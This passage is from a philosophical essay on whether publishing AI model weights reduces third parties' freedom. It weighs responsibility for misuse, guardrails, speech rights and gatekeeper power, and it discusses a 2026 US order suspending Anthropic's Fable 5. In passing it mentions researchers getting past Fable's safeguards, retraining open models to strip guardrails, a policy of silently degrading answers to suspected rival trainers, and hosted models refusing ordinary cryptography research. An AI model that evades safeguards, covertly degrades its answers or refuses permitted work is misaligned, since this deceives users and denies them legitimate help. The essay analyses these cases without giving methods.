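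The post suggests that third parties could also lose freedom through surveillance. If governments cannot control who has a dangerous model, they may try to watch everyone, since, according to the post, no other defence is currently available. The neighbour could then lose her privacy to her own government even if no stranger ever attacked her hospital. This argument depends on a prediction about governments, and it adds another free choice, the government's, between the laboratory's release of the model and her loss.

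### Whose act was it?

The argument is weakest where the harm depends on the free choice of whoever misuses the model. If a stranger uses a released model to lock a hospital's records, the stranger chose to do that, while the laboratory only published some files. Seger and colleagues themselves wrote that "open-sourcing is not to blame for the malicious use of AI", although it risks spreading dangerous abilities to malicious people.

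The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended a general principle that would clear the laboratory of responsibility. Pomona College's course page *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) explains his argument, published in 1981. In his example, terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth held that Abrams must refuse, and that if the terrorists then destroy the city, they are responsible, not Abrams. By this "principle of the intervening action", a person is no longer responsible for a harm if someone else, who knows the circumstances, steps in and causes it intentionally or recklessly. Gewirth reasoned that the later act is the more direct cause and is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs.

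Lawyers have a narrower rule. Bazargan-Forward's *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (2016) quotes the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act "normally" relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if the two were not working together. This rule leaves room for exceptions, and for moral duties that criminal law does not enforce.

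Gewirth's broader principle seems right about Abrams partly because the terrorists demand something so terrible. If they had asked only for his umbrella and destroyed the city when he refused, the principle would still clear him completely, which is hard to believe. Another Pomona College course page raises the same objection in general terms, saying that the principle seems too strong when giving in would violate nobody's rights. The appeal to sufficiency is also doubtful, because the stranger's decision was not enough by itself to close the hospital. He also needed an unfixed flaw and a model that could find it.

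Bazargan-Forward gives a more ordinary example. A construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal drives it and damages someone's property. If the vandal escapes, the victims may demand compensation from the worker, who was in a position to know the risk. In a companion case, the worker forgets to set the parking brake and a gale pushes the bulldozer into the property. It would be odd to hold the worker responsible for the damage in the second case but not in the first.

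The vandal still acts worse than the worker. In Bazargan-Forward's view, the vandal also wrongs the worker, because he uses the worker's mistake for an end the worker rejects and so makes him answerable for the damage. Similarly, the stranger who attacks the hospital wrongs the laboratory as well as the patients.

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, defends a stronger claim. In Blomberg's example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead, so he truthfully tells Omar, a violent man, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer knows there is an 80% chance that Omar will freely decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar does so, and Blomberg argues that Stringer is as blameworthy as if he had fired a gun himself with an 80% chance of killing Mouzone. But Stringer intended the death. Blomberg thinks that people who are merely reckless or negligent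 about what others will do can also be responsible, though less than fully blameworthy. A laboratory that publishes to help defenders would deserve no more blame than such people do.

An act further removed from the harm also tends to impose less risk on each potential victim. Suppose a release gives each hospital a 10% chance of being attacked, and each attack has a 50% chance of stopping the hospital's operations. A stranger who attacks a hospital imposes a 50% risk on its patients, while the laboratory that released the model imposes a 5% risk. But a release can affect a thousand hospitals, and at these invented odds it would lead to about fifty closures, far more than a typical stranger would cause.

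### Handing tools to people one never meets

Another of Bazargan-Forward's cases is closer to open release, because a laboratory publishes for the whole world, whereas the worker left his keys where one vandal found them. A man gets rid of his gun collection by throwing it out of his car window in a high-crime district, and someone picks up one of the guns and commits a murder. The man is accountable even though he wanted nobody hurt and didn't know who would find the guns.

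So the laboratory is not excused by never having known the stranger. But the man had no good reason to scatter his guns, whereas a laboratory may have excellent reasons to publish a model that most people will use well. Bazargan-Forward discusses only conduct that was already wrong because of what it might enable. The argument therefore implies that a laboratory that was wrong to publish cannot excuse itself by blaming the stranger, but it does not establish that publishing was wrong.

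Levente Szentkirályi of the University of Colorado Boulder argues in CU Boulder Today's *Do gun manufacturers have a duty to prevent violence?* (2025) that gun makers owe the public reasonable precautions even if nobody can prove that their conduct causes shootings. They could redesign guns so that owners can't convert them into automatic weapons, control distribution more strictly, and drop advertising that glorifies violence. He also takes the makers' own interests into account and does not aim to ban guns. By the same standard, a laboratory might weaken a model's most dangerous ability or give defenders a head start before publishing the model. It would wrong the patients if it skipped precautions it could reasonably have taken.

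A laboratory has to take its precautions before it publishes a model's weights, whereas a gun maker can still tighten its distribution after a shooting. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses a related question, how responsible people are for misuse of the hacking tools they build on top of AI models. It draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who by default assigns full responsibility to everyone whose acts contribute to a bad outcome, whatever they intended. Toolmakers deserve less blame, however, if they could not foresee or prevent the misuse, for instance because someone later put a different model into the tool. A laboratory cannot prevent misuse of weights it has published either, but it chose to give up that power. It can therefore cite its inability to intervene as an excuse for what happens afterwards, but not for the decision to publish.

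American law requires less of gun makers than Szentkirályi does. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against seven of them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's opinion that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to make obey the law. But the Court was deciding whether the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales, under a statute that shields the gun industry from many lawsuits. Dorf on Law's *When to Hold Businesses Accountable for the Bad Acts of their Customers?* (2021) notes that most businesses have no such shield. It suggests asking whether a seller had notice of a customer's intentions, how common illicit use is, and whether the seller took reasonable precautions. A laboratory that allows anonymous downloads has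 no notice of what a downloader intends, but it also forgoes the obvious precaution of checking who the downloader is.

### What scientists owe when they publish

Scientists have long argued about whether they must consider how others will use their findings. Some say they need not, a view Douglas (2014) calls "scientific isolationism" in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. Douglas objects that we would not accept this from other people who supply useful but dangerous things. For example, a company that sells cleaning chemicals should consider the risk that some customers will use them to make illegal drugs.

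Douglas argues that scientists often know something about how people will use a discovery, in reply to the objection that nobody knows. Misuse is more likely if there is a clear way to turn a finding into a weapon and known groups want such a weapon.

Another argument for open release is that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Douglas gives a counterexample from research that made the H5N1 flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 the scientists involved agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the voluntary pause lasted a year. Delays of that length might give others time to prepare defences. Even a scientist whose own work makes no difference may have a reason not to join a group whose combined work makes misuse possible.

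The defence that Douglas takes most seriously is a division of moral labour. A defence lawyer can concentrate on her client because the court is responsible for justice, and perhaps a scientist can leave misuse to regulators. But this works only if regulators address misuse, and Douglas doubted that they were doing so for much dual-use research. A laboratory that relies on this defence needs to identify someone who assessed its model.

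Douglas defends a duty to assess likely uses, which is much weaker than a duty to keep quiet. The duty applies with even more force to weights than to scientific papers, because someone who reads a paper still has to understand it and do the laboratory work, while a hacking model can do much of the stranger's work for him. Together, these replies make it hard to believe that the stranger's choice removes all of the laboratory's responsibility, even if he bears most of the blame.

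### Less free, wronged, or grounds for a ban

Someone can accept that open release takes freedom from third parties and still oppose a ban, or even deny that the laboratory did anything wrong. Showing that the laboratory acted wrongly requires further argument, and justifying a ban requires more still.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The release reduces someone's freedom | She would have been freer if the laboratory had not published |
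| The release wrongs her | The laboratory shares responsibility for her loss and had no good enough reason to expose her to it |
| Governments should forbid the release | A ban would work, and would protect more freedom than it cost |

Gewirth could agree that the release made the woman less free. The stranger might bear all the responsibility for an attack that he could not have carried out without the model. The question of marginal risk is whether he could have carried it out anyway, and a similar question comes up in the arms trade. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (Christensen, 2022) examines a common argument from politicians that selling weapons to a brutal regime can be permissible because its victims would be no better off without the sale.

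A release that added no risk might still have wronged the woman. The legal philosopher John Gardner's encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* discusses a killer who buys a gun from someone but could have used another gun. Under a well-known test, something contributes to an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce it. The gun he bought passes because the conditions that were enough for the killing would not have been enough without it. The seller therefore contributed to a death that would have happened anyway. Hart and Honoré, who helped develop the test, were reluctant to accept this result. If the result is right, a laboratory could share in a wrong against the woman without making her any less free than she would otherwise have been.

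People can also lose freedom without being wronged. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that give viruses new abilities, explains the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine permits an act with a foreseen bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the person does not intend the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad. A laboratory that publishes a model to help defenders can plausibly meet every condition except the last. The woman's complaint then depends on how much good the release did and whether a safer method could have achieved most of it. Nobody asked for her consent, which might have excused a worse balance of good and bad.

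Even if the release did wrong her, the government may have to permit it. Douglas distinguishes what a scientist should do from how much freedom the state should give scientists, since a scientist who is legally free to publish still has to decide whether to. A ban would have to keep the model from people like the stranger, and Amodei's point about American companies shows how easily it could fail. A ban would also restrict everyone who wanted the model for good purposes, including the hospital. But a government does not need to show that a laboratory has wronged anyone before it restricts a release, just as it can set a speed limit on an empty road.

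Seger and colleagues call on governments to use liability, licensing, fines or other penalties when the stakes are high enough. They want governments to study the costs and legal feasibility of these measures first. They argue for withholding weights only when a rigorous assessment finds a model too risky.

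## The case that only the misuser takes freedom

On the simplest account of freedom, a person loses it only when someone else stops her from doing something, and publishing a file stops nobody. After the release, the woman due for surgery can do everything she could do before, and she can also download the model. She loses her operation only when the stranger locks the hospital's records. On this view, only he has taken freedom from anyone, so the law should pursue him without restricting the model.

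Restricting the model does limit what people can do. If one downloader in ten thousand is a criminal (an invented figure), keeping the model from him also keeps it from 9,999 people who would have harmed nobody. But counting the people affected isn't enough to decide whether restriction is justified, because most of the 9,999 would lose a convenient tool, while the criminal's victims might lose far more.

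Holding toolmakers responsible also gives them a reason to control their customers. The Volokh Conspiracy post *Journal of Free Speech Law*, which introduces an essay on the subject, calls this the "Reverse Spider-Man Principle", meaning that with great responsibility comes great power. In the early 1900s some American courts refused to make telephone companies cut off suspected bookmakers, partly because they did not want the companies to judge their customers' morals. The California Supreme Court later refused to make landlords turn away suspected gang members, fearing that landlords would reject whole families because of how their teenage children dressed. Similarly, a laboratory liable for its downloaders' crimes would probably stop publishing weights, offer hosted access instead and monitor its users. The post treats this as a drawback to weigh, and accepts that imposing responsibility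 is sometimes justified.

American law does not simply leave tools alone. According to *How Should AI Liability Work?*, no US statute shields software from tort claims, which are civil lawsuits over wrongful injuries. Pursuing the stranger also has limits. He may live in a country that won't extradite him, and even if a court convicts him, the woman has still missed her operation.

### When a developer may restrict its users

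The philosopher Kevin Mills (2024), in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, offers a more careful argument for letting people use technology as they like. He defines a guardrail as a restriction on what a technology can do that keeps people from misusing it, by some standard of misuse. Mills thinks there can be excellent reasons for guardrails and that developers are sometimes morally obliged to add them, but he objects to giving developers unrestricted authority to do so.

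His conclusions, together with accounts of a talk he gave in 2023, suggest an argument along these lines:

1. People are free to pursue many ends that others dislike or think wrong, provided they respect other people's rights.
2. A guardrail can keep a user from pursuing such an end. Tang Institute's *Moral Guardrails in ChatGPT*, an account of the talk, gives the example that ChatGPT would refuse to write a story about the Covid vaccine causing major health problems.
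3. A user who meets a refusal usually cannot build a replacement. According to The Phillipian's *MIT Postdoctoral Associate Kevin Mills Explores Ethics of Moral Guardrails* (2023), he contrasted the technology he had experimented with when growing up with generative AI, which takes more computing power and training data than ordinary people can get.
4. If a developer may add any guardrail for any reason, what users can do with the technology depends on whether the developer approves of their purposes.
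5. That is incompatible with proper respect for their freedom, even if the developer happens to be tolerant.

An obvious objection is that nobody is entitled to the product. A company that makes only blunt knives does not disrespect people who wanted sharp ones, so it is unclear why a company that makes a cautious chatbot disrespects its users. A possible reply is that the knife maker decides what to make, while the chatbot's developer has built a model that can write the story and then decides which users' stories deserve writing. But training gives a model both its abilities and its refusals, so this distinction is not so clear. The argument that refusals disrespect users is stronger when a few companies control a technology that most people need, because users cannot easily go elsewhere.

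Mills allows guardrails for two purposes. The first is to prevent accidental misuse. If someone asks how to mix two cleaning products that would give off a poisonous gas together, stopping her serves her own aims. The second is to prevent people from using the technology to violate others' rights, as long as the guardrail is proportionate. Refusing to help with a break-in at a hospital would normally qualify, but refusing to write the vaccine story would not, unless the user meant to pass it off as news and thereby violate someone's rights.

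The exception for rights gives third parties substantial protection. It allows a developer to restrict users before anyone has attacked anyone, and to restrict innocent users along with guilty ones if the burden on the innocent is proportionate. Someone who accepts the exception cannot argue that, because precautions disrespect users, the law should always leave tools unrestricted and act only after an attack. The exception covers the woman whose hospital the stranger attacks and, indirectly, her neighbour, since a guardrail that prevents attacks makes both hospitals safer. It does not cover every loss of options that other people's use of a model might cause. For example, it does not apply if a rival firm uses the model to outcompete the woman's employer and she loses her job, because nobody has violated her rights.

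Mills concludes that we may have to get used to developers releasing technologies that some people will inevitably misuse. He calls the use of technology in ways we disagree with "one of the costs of liberty", and one worth bearing. This is persuasive about the vaccine story, where most people who disagree just have to put up with it. In the hospital case, the woman is harmed by what the stranger does with that liberty. She also gains from living in a society where people can make and use things without asking permission, but whether she gains enough depends on how likely and how serious the attacks are. His exception for rights suggests that he would not ask her to put up with an attack that a proportionate guardrail could have prevented.

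### Guardrails on a published model

Mills makes his case about technologies in general and does not mention open weights in his summary. How his case applies to open weights depends mostly on what counts as "proportionate". A proportionate measure has to do enough good to justify the burden it puts on everyone else.

Perfect safeguards cannot be required, even for a hosted model. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite string of text, a filter can block all forbidden text and nothing else only if some algorithm can always tell whether a text breaks the rules. An algorithm can check for a banned word, but none can always predict whether a program will ever do damage. For rules that no algorithm can always check, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. The proof does not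 show how often real filters make mistakes, so they may still be useful.

A guardrail against accidents can work about as well on a published model as on a hosted one. Someone mixing cleaning products does not want to poison herself, so she has no reason to remove the model's warning.

A guardrail against violating other people's rights has to stop people who want to remove it, but anyone can retrain the published model to hack "all day long", as *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts it. The guardrail may still stop some people who act on impulse and never look for an altered copy. Otherwise, it barely restricts honest users or protects third parties, because anyone can remove it.

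A laboratory could instead weaken the model's hacking ability before release, as Moonshot said it had done with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this also deprives the hospital's security team of that ability, and someone may train it back in. The laboratory could also rely on licence terms. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examines 30 developers' policies, which forbid particular uses in legally binding terms. Such terms give a developer grounds to act against a business that breaks them, but a stranger who is already committing a serious crime is unlikely to worry about breaching a contract.

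If a model is dangerous enough to require a guardrail against such crimes, and a published copy can't keep one, the laboratory should not publish it in that form. Mills's argument then supports hosted access, but hosting gives the laboratory the authority he warns against, unless someone can hold the laboratory to his two purposes. For a model that people could rarely use to violate anyone's rights, the same argument supports publication.

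### Selling poisons

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society may use force or social pressure against a person only to prevent harm to others, never merely for the person's own good. This is the best-known principle for deciding when society may restrict someone.

The harm principle allows society to act before anyone is hurt, because "probability of damage" counts as well as damage. But *On Liberty* also says that harm to others does not always justify interference. For example, someone who wins a competitive examination disappoints the other candidates, but that does not justify stopping him. Supporters and opponents of open release can therefore accept the harm principle and still disagree about whether the risk of misuse justifies restricting release.

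Mill comes closest to the question of dual-use models when he discusses the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he argues, governments could rightly ban it. But people also need it for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would prevent those too. He objects on behalf of the buyers, not the sellers, because the buyers' liberty is at stake. He therefore looks for precautions that make poisoning harder without hindering honest buyers. The table applies his views on poison, and one of his remarks about alcohol, to AI models.

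| Measure | Mill's view | With hosted access | With open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A warning label | Acceptable, since no buyer can wish not to know of the danger | Easy | Easy |
| A register of each buyer's name, address and stated purpose | Acceptable, since it hardly hinders honest buyers | The provider can keep one | It would cover only people who download from the laboratory, not those who get a copy from someone else |
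| A medical certificate for every purchase | Objectionable, since it is always expensive and sometimes impossible to get | The provider could approve each user in advance | The laboratory could approve the first recipients, who could then pass copies on |
| A special restriction on someone who has been violent when drunk | Acceptable | The provider can close the person's account | Nobody can take back the person's copy |

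The passage seems to help defenders of open release. Mill opposes banning a substance that can kill people, and even opposes requiring every buyer to get a doctor's approval. He also warns that governments can easily abuse their power to prevent crime, because almost anything people do could make some crime easier. A government rule that only approved security firms may use a hacking model would be much like requiring a doctor's approval.

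But Mill doesn't defend selling poison anonymously. He accepts that the shopkeeper may have to ask why the customer wants it and write down the answer, and that a customer without a prescription may have to bring a witness. The GNU Project rules out such questions, because it holds that users should be free to run a program for any purpose without telling the developer. In the same passage, Mill says that anyone, even a private person, may step in when they see someone evidently preparing a crime. A provider that can see requests may be able to do this, but a laboratory that has published its model's weights never sees them.

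Mill's register works because a murderer has to buy poison from a shop and the police can use the shop's records to find him. One legitimate recipient of a published model can supply copies to the whole world, so records of who received it may not identify an attacker. Even an identified attacker may be beyond the reach of the police. Hosted access, though, can involve much closer surveillance than anything in *On Liberty*, where the shopkeeper records the sale but does not monitor how the buyer uses the poison. The nearest modern equivalent would be hosted access with identity checks at the start and little monitoring afterwards, which would catch fewer attackers than closer monitoring.

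The poisons passage therefore counts both against banning dual-use models and against releasing them to anonymous strangers. Which objection matters more depends on whether the released model is like an ordinary poison, with many honest uses and a limited number of victims, or something much worse.

### Weights as speech

Some defenders of open release appeal to the laboratory's own freedom of expression. Zuzanna Warso makes this case in Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), which responds to Seger and colleagues. Warso argues that models communicate ideas because they contain patterns and knowledge drawn from their training data. The First Amendment protects computer code in the United States, and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to publish research results. A law against publishing models would therefore interfere with free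 expression.

Warso accepts that governments may limit expression if the limit is proportionate to its aim, but thinks a precautionary restriction on open models would be disproportionate. Warso compares an open model to a book that explains how to set up a life sciences laboratory. A few readers might use the book to make something dangerous, but that would not justify banning it. In Warso's view, governments should instead try to prevent actual misuse and make society more resilient.

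Part of this argument is out of date. In 2023 Open Future could dismiss the worst fears as speculation, but by August 2026 Z.ai was concerned enough about its own model's hacking ability to delay publishing the weights. Whether a restriction is proportionate depends on the size of the danger, so one that was disproportionate in 2023 might not be now.

The comparison with a book is also doubtful, because a hacking model can do much of its user's work. Hardly anyone who downloads a file of 753 billion weights intends to study them. Some researchers do, to learn how models work, so a ban would restrict inquiry as well as use. But a government could say, with some reason, that it was restricting what the file does and not the ideas in it.

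*Free to Speak Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026) considers whether training a model is a form of expression. In a Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Kagan's reasoning treated platforms' moderation choices as expressive. The author thinks training a model is at least as expressive, which suggests a presumption against regulating chatbots. But the author also gives a reason for doubt. On the standard account, conduct is expressive only if someone means it to convey a particular message that an audience would recognise. Users may not think a developer is saying anything when it trains its model not to indulge violent fantasies.

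If training a model is speech, though, so is training it to refuse. The Constitution might then protect guardrails as well as published weights, and a law that limited developers to the two purposes Mills allows could be as constitutionally suspect as a ban on open release.

Even if the speech argument succeeds completely, third parties may still lose freedom. A newspaper may have a legal right to print the address of a woman hiding from a violent husband, but she is less free once it does. The right to free speech limits what a government may do about such losses, but does not settle whether the newspaper should have printed the address.

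### "Only outlaws will have AI"

Opponents of gun control say that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay written a month after the industry's open letter, reports that people use the same slogan about AI. They mean that bad people will get open models whatever the law says, and that good people can use open models to defend themselves.

Whether criminals would get a comparable model anyway is a question of marginal risk. One objection to the claim about defence, which also applies to guns, is that arming everyone can make people less free even if nobody fires a shot. In a town where nobody carries a gun, a shopkeeper can safely argue with a rude customer. If half the town starts carrying guns, she has to consider in any quarrel that the other person may be armed, even though nobody has threatened her. She can give way or get a gun herself.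 If she gets one, her unarmed neighbours have more reason to do the same, and the police have one more armed person to worry about. In the end everyone may be armed, no safer than before, and no longer able to live there safely without a gun.

Ferretti's account of freedom explains this loss well, because a combination of options has disappeared. Republican theorists would add that people who are still unarmed now depend on the goodwill of those who carry guns. Gun owners can reply that burglars who don't know which houses contain guns may avoid them all, so armed households protect unarmed ones. How much freedom the unarmed lose depends partly on which effect is larger, and that is an empirical question.

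If anyone can download a powerful AI hacking model, a hospital may need a security team with an equally powerful one just to stay as safe as it was. A large hospital can pay for this more easily than a village clinic. A retired man who wants nothing to do with AI may need it to keep his savings safe.

Some other differences between guns and AI models favour open release. When a security team uses a model to find a flaw in widely used software and the supplier fixes it, everyone who installs the fix is safer, including people who have never used an AI model. Gun owners cannot share protection so easily. People also buy guns mainly as weapons, whereas most uses of a general AI model have nothing to do with attack. In this respect a model is more like poison, though some of its uses are much more valuable than poison's.

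Other differences between guns and models count against open release. Lee (2025) notes in *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?* that authorities can track guns, license them and revoke the licences, while nobody can retract a released model. A gunman has to be near his victims, but one person with a model can attack hospitals on several continents. Owning a gun may also deter an attacker who can see it, whereas owning a model is unlikely to deter an anonymous attacker who doesn't expect to be found.

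The slogan is also much more convincing about models that are already public. If a government banned people from possessing a model they had already downloaded, law-abiding users would delete their copies and criminals would keep theirs. Before a model is published, criminals can't download it and almost certainly can't train one of that size themselves. They would have to steal the weights or wait for another laboratory to publish something similar.

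The essay's author is neutral about open weights and would be shocked if defenders prevented even a small disaster, but still advises opponents of open models not to campaign for a ban yet. Governments rarely act against a danger in advance but react strongly once it has hurt people, so the first serious wave of AI-assisted crime would bring restrictions anyway. The author admits that accepting such losses sounds callous, and that AI might make biological attacks vastly deadlier before any small attack had served as a warning.

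## The case that gatekeepers are the greater threat to freedom

If a laboratory keeps a model's weights private, someone still has to decide who may use the model. Some defenders of open release think that the few companies that decide, and the governments they must obey, threaten more people's freedom than criminals with downloaded models do. They can accept that a stranger with an open model may prevent the woman's operation, and still hold that third parties would lose more under gatekeepers.

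### Dissidents and hosted models

Alex Gladstein, chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation, makes this case in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). He imagines a dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, who has until dawn to plan a protest and can finish in time only with AI. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions. A government can ask for them, or a spy or disloyal employee can steal them. Gladstein says big AI companies comply with governments' requests so they can stay in business in some countries, and he cites OpenAI's transparency reports. If she runs an open model on her laptop, no company has a record to hand over.

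A journalist with an unpublished story has the same problem, and so do election monitors who don't want the ruling party to learn their plans. Many people can't even sign up, because providers generally require a credit card from a bank they trust. Gladstein says this excludes billions of people, especially under authoritarian regimes. His further claim that no one can stop a person from downloading a model goes too far, since a government can block websites and punish people for what is on their computers. According to HRF, Russia's digital ministry has proposed laws that could restrict or ban foreign AI models.

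HRF has worked with dozens of activists. Some have used AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a person's behalf, to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. These successes are better evidence for the value of AI than for the value of open weights. Gladstein's earlier essay, *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, explains that the agent software that prompted HRF's training work can run on any model, including Claude and ChatGPT.

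Gladstein also concedes that running AI on one's own device is "still in the early stages". Anyone can run a small open model on a phone, but it won't be powerful enough for the agents that activists need. A better computer helps, and HRF reports that Meta has released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model built to power private agents on a Mac or PC. A dissident with only a phone can either run a private model that is too weak for the work or send her plans to a stronger model on someone else's computer.

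### People who never use AI

Suppose a nurse tells a journalist that officials are hiding deaths at a military hospital, and the journalist pastes the notes into a hosted model to check them against public records. The nurse may never have used AI, but her safety now depends on whether the provider keeps the notes secret and whether her government can make it hand them over. If the police identify her, she could lose her job or go to prison. If they never ask, she is still in the position of the neighbour whose hospital has an unfixed flaw. (She could fairly blame the journalist first.)

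Measures that protect other third parties can put the nurse at greater risk. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect and study attempts to get round the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that this harms its relations with customers. The records could help Anthropic catch the stranger who is preparing to attack a hospital, but they could also lead the police to the nurse.

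Refusals can also affect people who don't use the models. In December 2026, after AI companies had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, Anthropic announced broad new restrictions on using its models for work in that field. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), the cryptographer Paul Grubbs objects that hosted models are refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic research, in some cases with work the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that the restrictions could stifle independent research and leave the field to the National Security Agency. People who bank online or send private messages rely on outside researchers to find weak encryption, even if they have never used a chatbot.

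### Providers as masters

The losses described so far follow if a provider or government acts. Republican theorists would count the unchecked power itself as domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) applies this idea to the algorithms behind online advertising and social media. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't give away the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he changes his behavior because of what a company's system might do, much as an enslaved man flatters his master. The dissident who asks a vaguer question than she wants to, or doesn't ask at all, does the same with far more at stake.

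Although users can leave, Hamilton argues that doing so can be extremely difficult, since Google collects data through email and document storage that people need for work. People who do leave still live under politicians and laws that other users' feeds have helped to shape. Another of Hamilton's cases is closer to hosted AI. Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI ended the campaign by blocking his access. That decision may have been sensible, but a private company made it for a whole electorate, most of whom had no dealings with OpenAI in the matter.

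A chatbot is easier to leave than a social network, because a user's friends don't have to move with her. If one provider refuses her, she can try another, so ten competing providers have much less power over her than a single one would. The argument from domination therefore applies most clearly to a concentrated market, or to a market where every provider answers to the same government.

Competition also works only if users know what a provider is doing. Anthropic had a policy under which it could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using its model to train rival systems, and it reversed the policy after researchers complained. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, objects less to the policy than to the company's belief that "the decision was theirs to make". Konwinski thinks many of the people running the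 leading laboratories are thoughtful, but that "good intentions are not a governance system". Republican theorists of freedom object to a kind master on the same grounds, because he still has unchecked power over others.

Open weights sometimes let people undo what a developer has built into a model. Stanley (2025), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Open vs. Closed*, gives the example of DeepSeek's Chinese models, which censored topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The search company Perplexity retrained one of them to remove the censorship. Stanley doubts that such repairs are always thorough, because material left out of the original training data may be harder to restore. But outsiders can't attempt these repairs on a closed model.

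### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw a hosted model. On June 9, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of the more restricted Mythos 5 with extra safeguards against hacking. On June 12, it received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off all users because it could not easily tell American users from foreign ones at that scale.

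The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the two sides disagree about what happened. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Amazon had warned the government that its researchers might have found a way past Fable's safeguards. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes. Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

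The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after Anthropic pulled the models (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos the week before (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

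The episode supports one part of the argument against gatekeepers. A government that most affected users could not vote for took away a tool overnight without a public explanation, and a downloaded model would have kept working. The promise to report malicious activity gives people like Gladstein's dissident a new reason to wonder who decides what is malicious, though the episode is not evidence that officials read anyone's questions.

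The harm was modest if measured by the options people lost. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", but they lost it for less than three weeks and could still use Anthropic's other models and its competitors'. The officials said their aim was to protect third parties from hackers. If Fable's safeguards were as weak as the officials feared, the order may have prevented an attack on a hospital. They could not have withdrawn an open model.

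Republicans would see a larger loss, one that did not end on June 30. Before the order, officials had considered export controls because they were worried about a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos. Duncan reports that Anthropic revoked the company's access and the officials held off. They got what they wanted without issuing an order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't share new models voluntarily, according to S&P Global.

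This power faced some checks, and its legal basis was doubtful. House members from both parties demanded an explanation, and a lawsuit was filed on June 23. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends a question to a hosted model never receives its weights or code, so it is a stretch to say that the company has exported the technology to them. But Kessler said that letters of this kind need no sign-off from other departments, and foreign customers could only wait through weeks of talks between officials and the company before access returned.

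Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted a statute to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That would make the power less arbitrary, though foreign users would still have no vote.

### Who signed the July letter

Six weeks after the order, the companies behind the open letter on open weights made a commercial case against gatekeepers. In Microsoft's copy of the letter, they called a small number of closed models "single points of failure" and argued that competition would keep AI's benefits from ending up "in a few hands". They wanted organisations to be able to control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier, but they did not mention dissidents. They asked policymakers to leave open models alone and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

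Other signatories besides chip makers also stood to gain. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out the computers that open models run on. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that would rather not pay for closed models. The letter also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which helps companies catch up with the leaders.

Self-interest explains some of the signatures less well. OpenAI and Google signed even though they sell access to closed models, and so did Amazon, whose warning had apparently set off the June order. On the other side, Bove reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Both sides' financial interests are a reason to check their claims, but they don't reduce the danger of concentrated power.

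### Secret police can download models too

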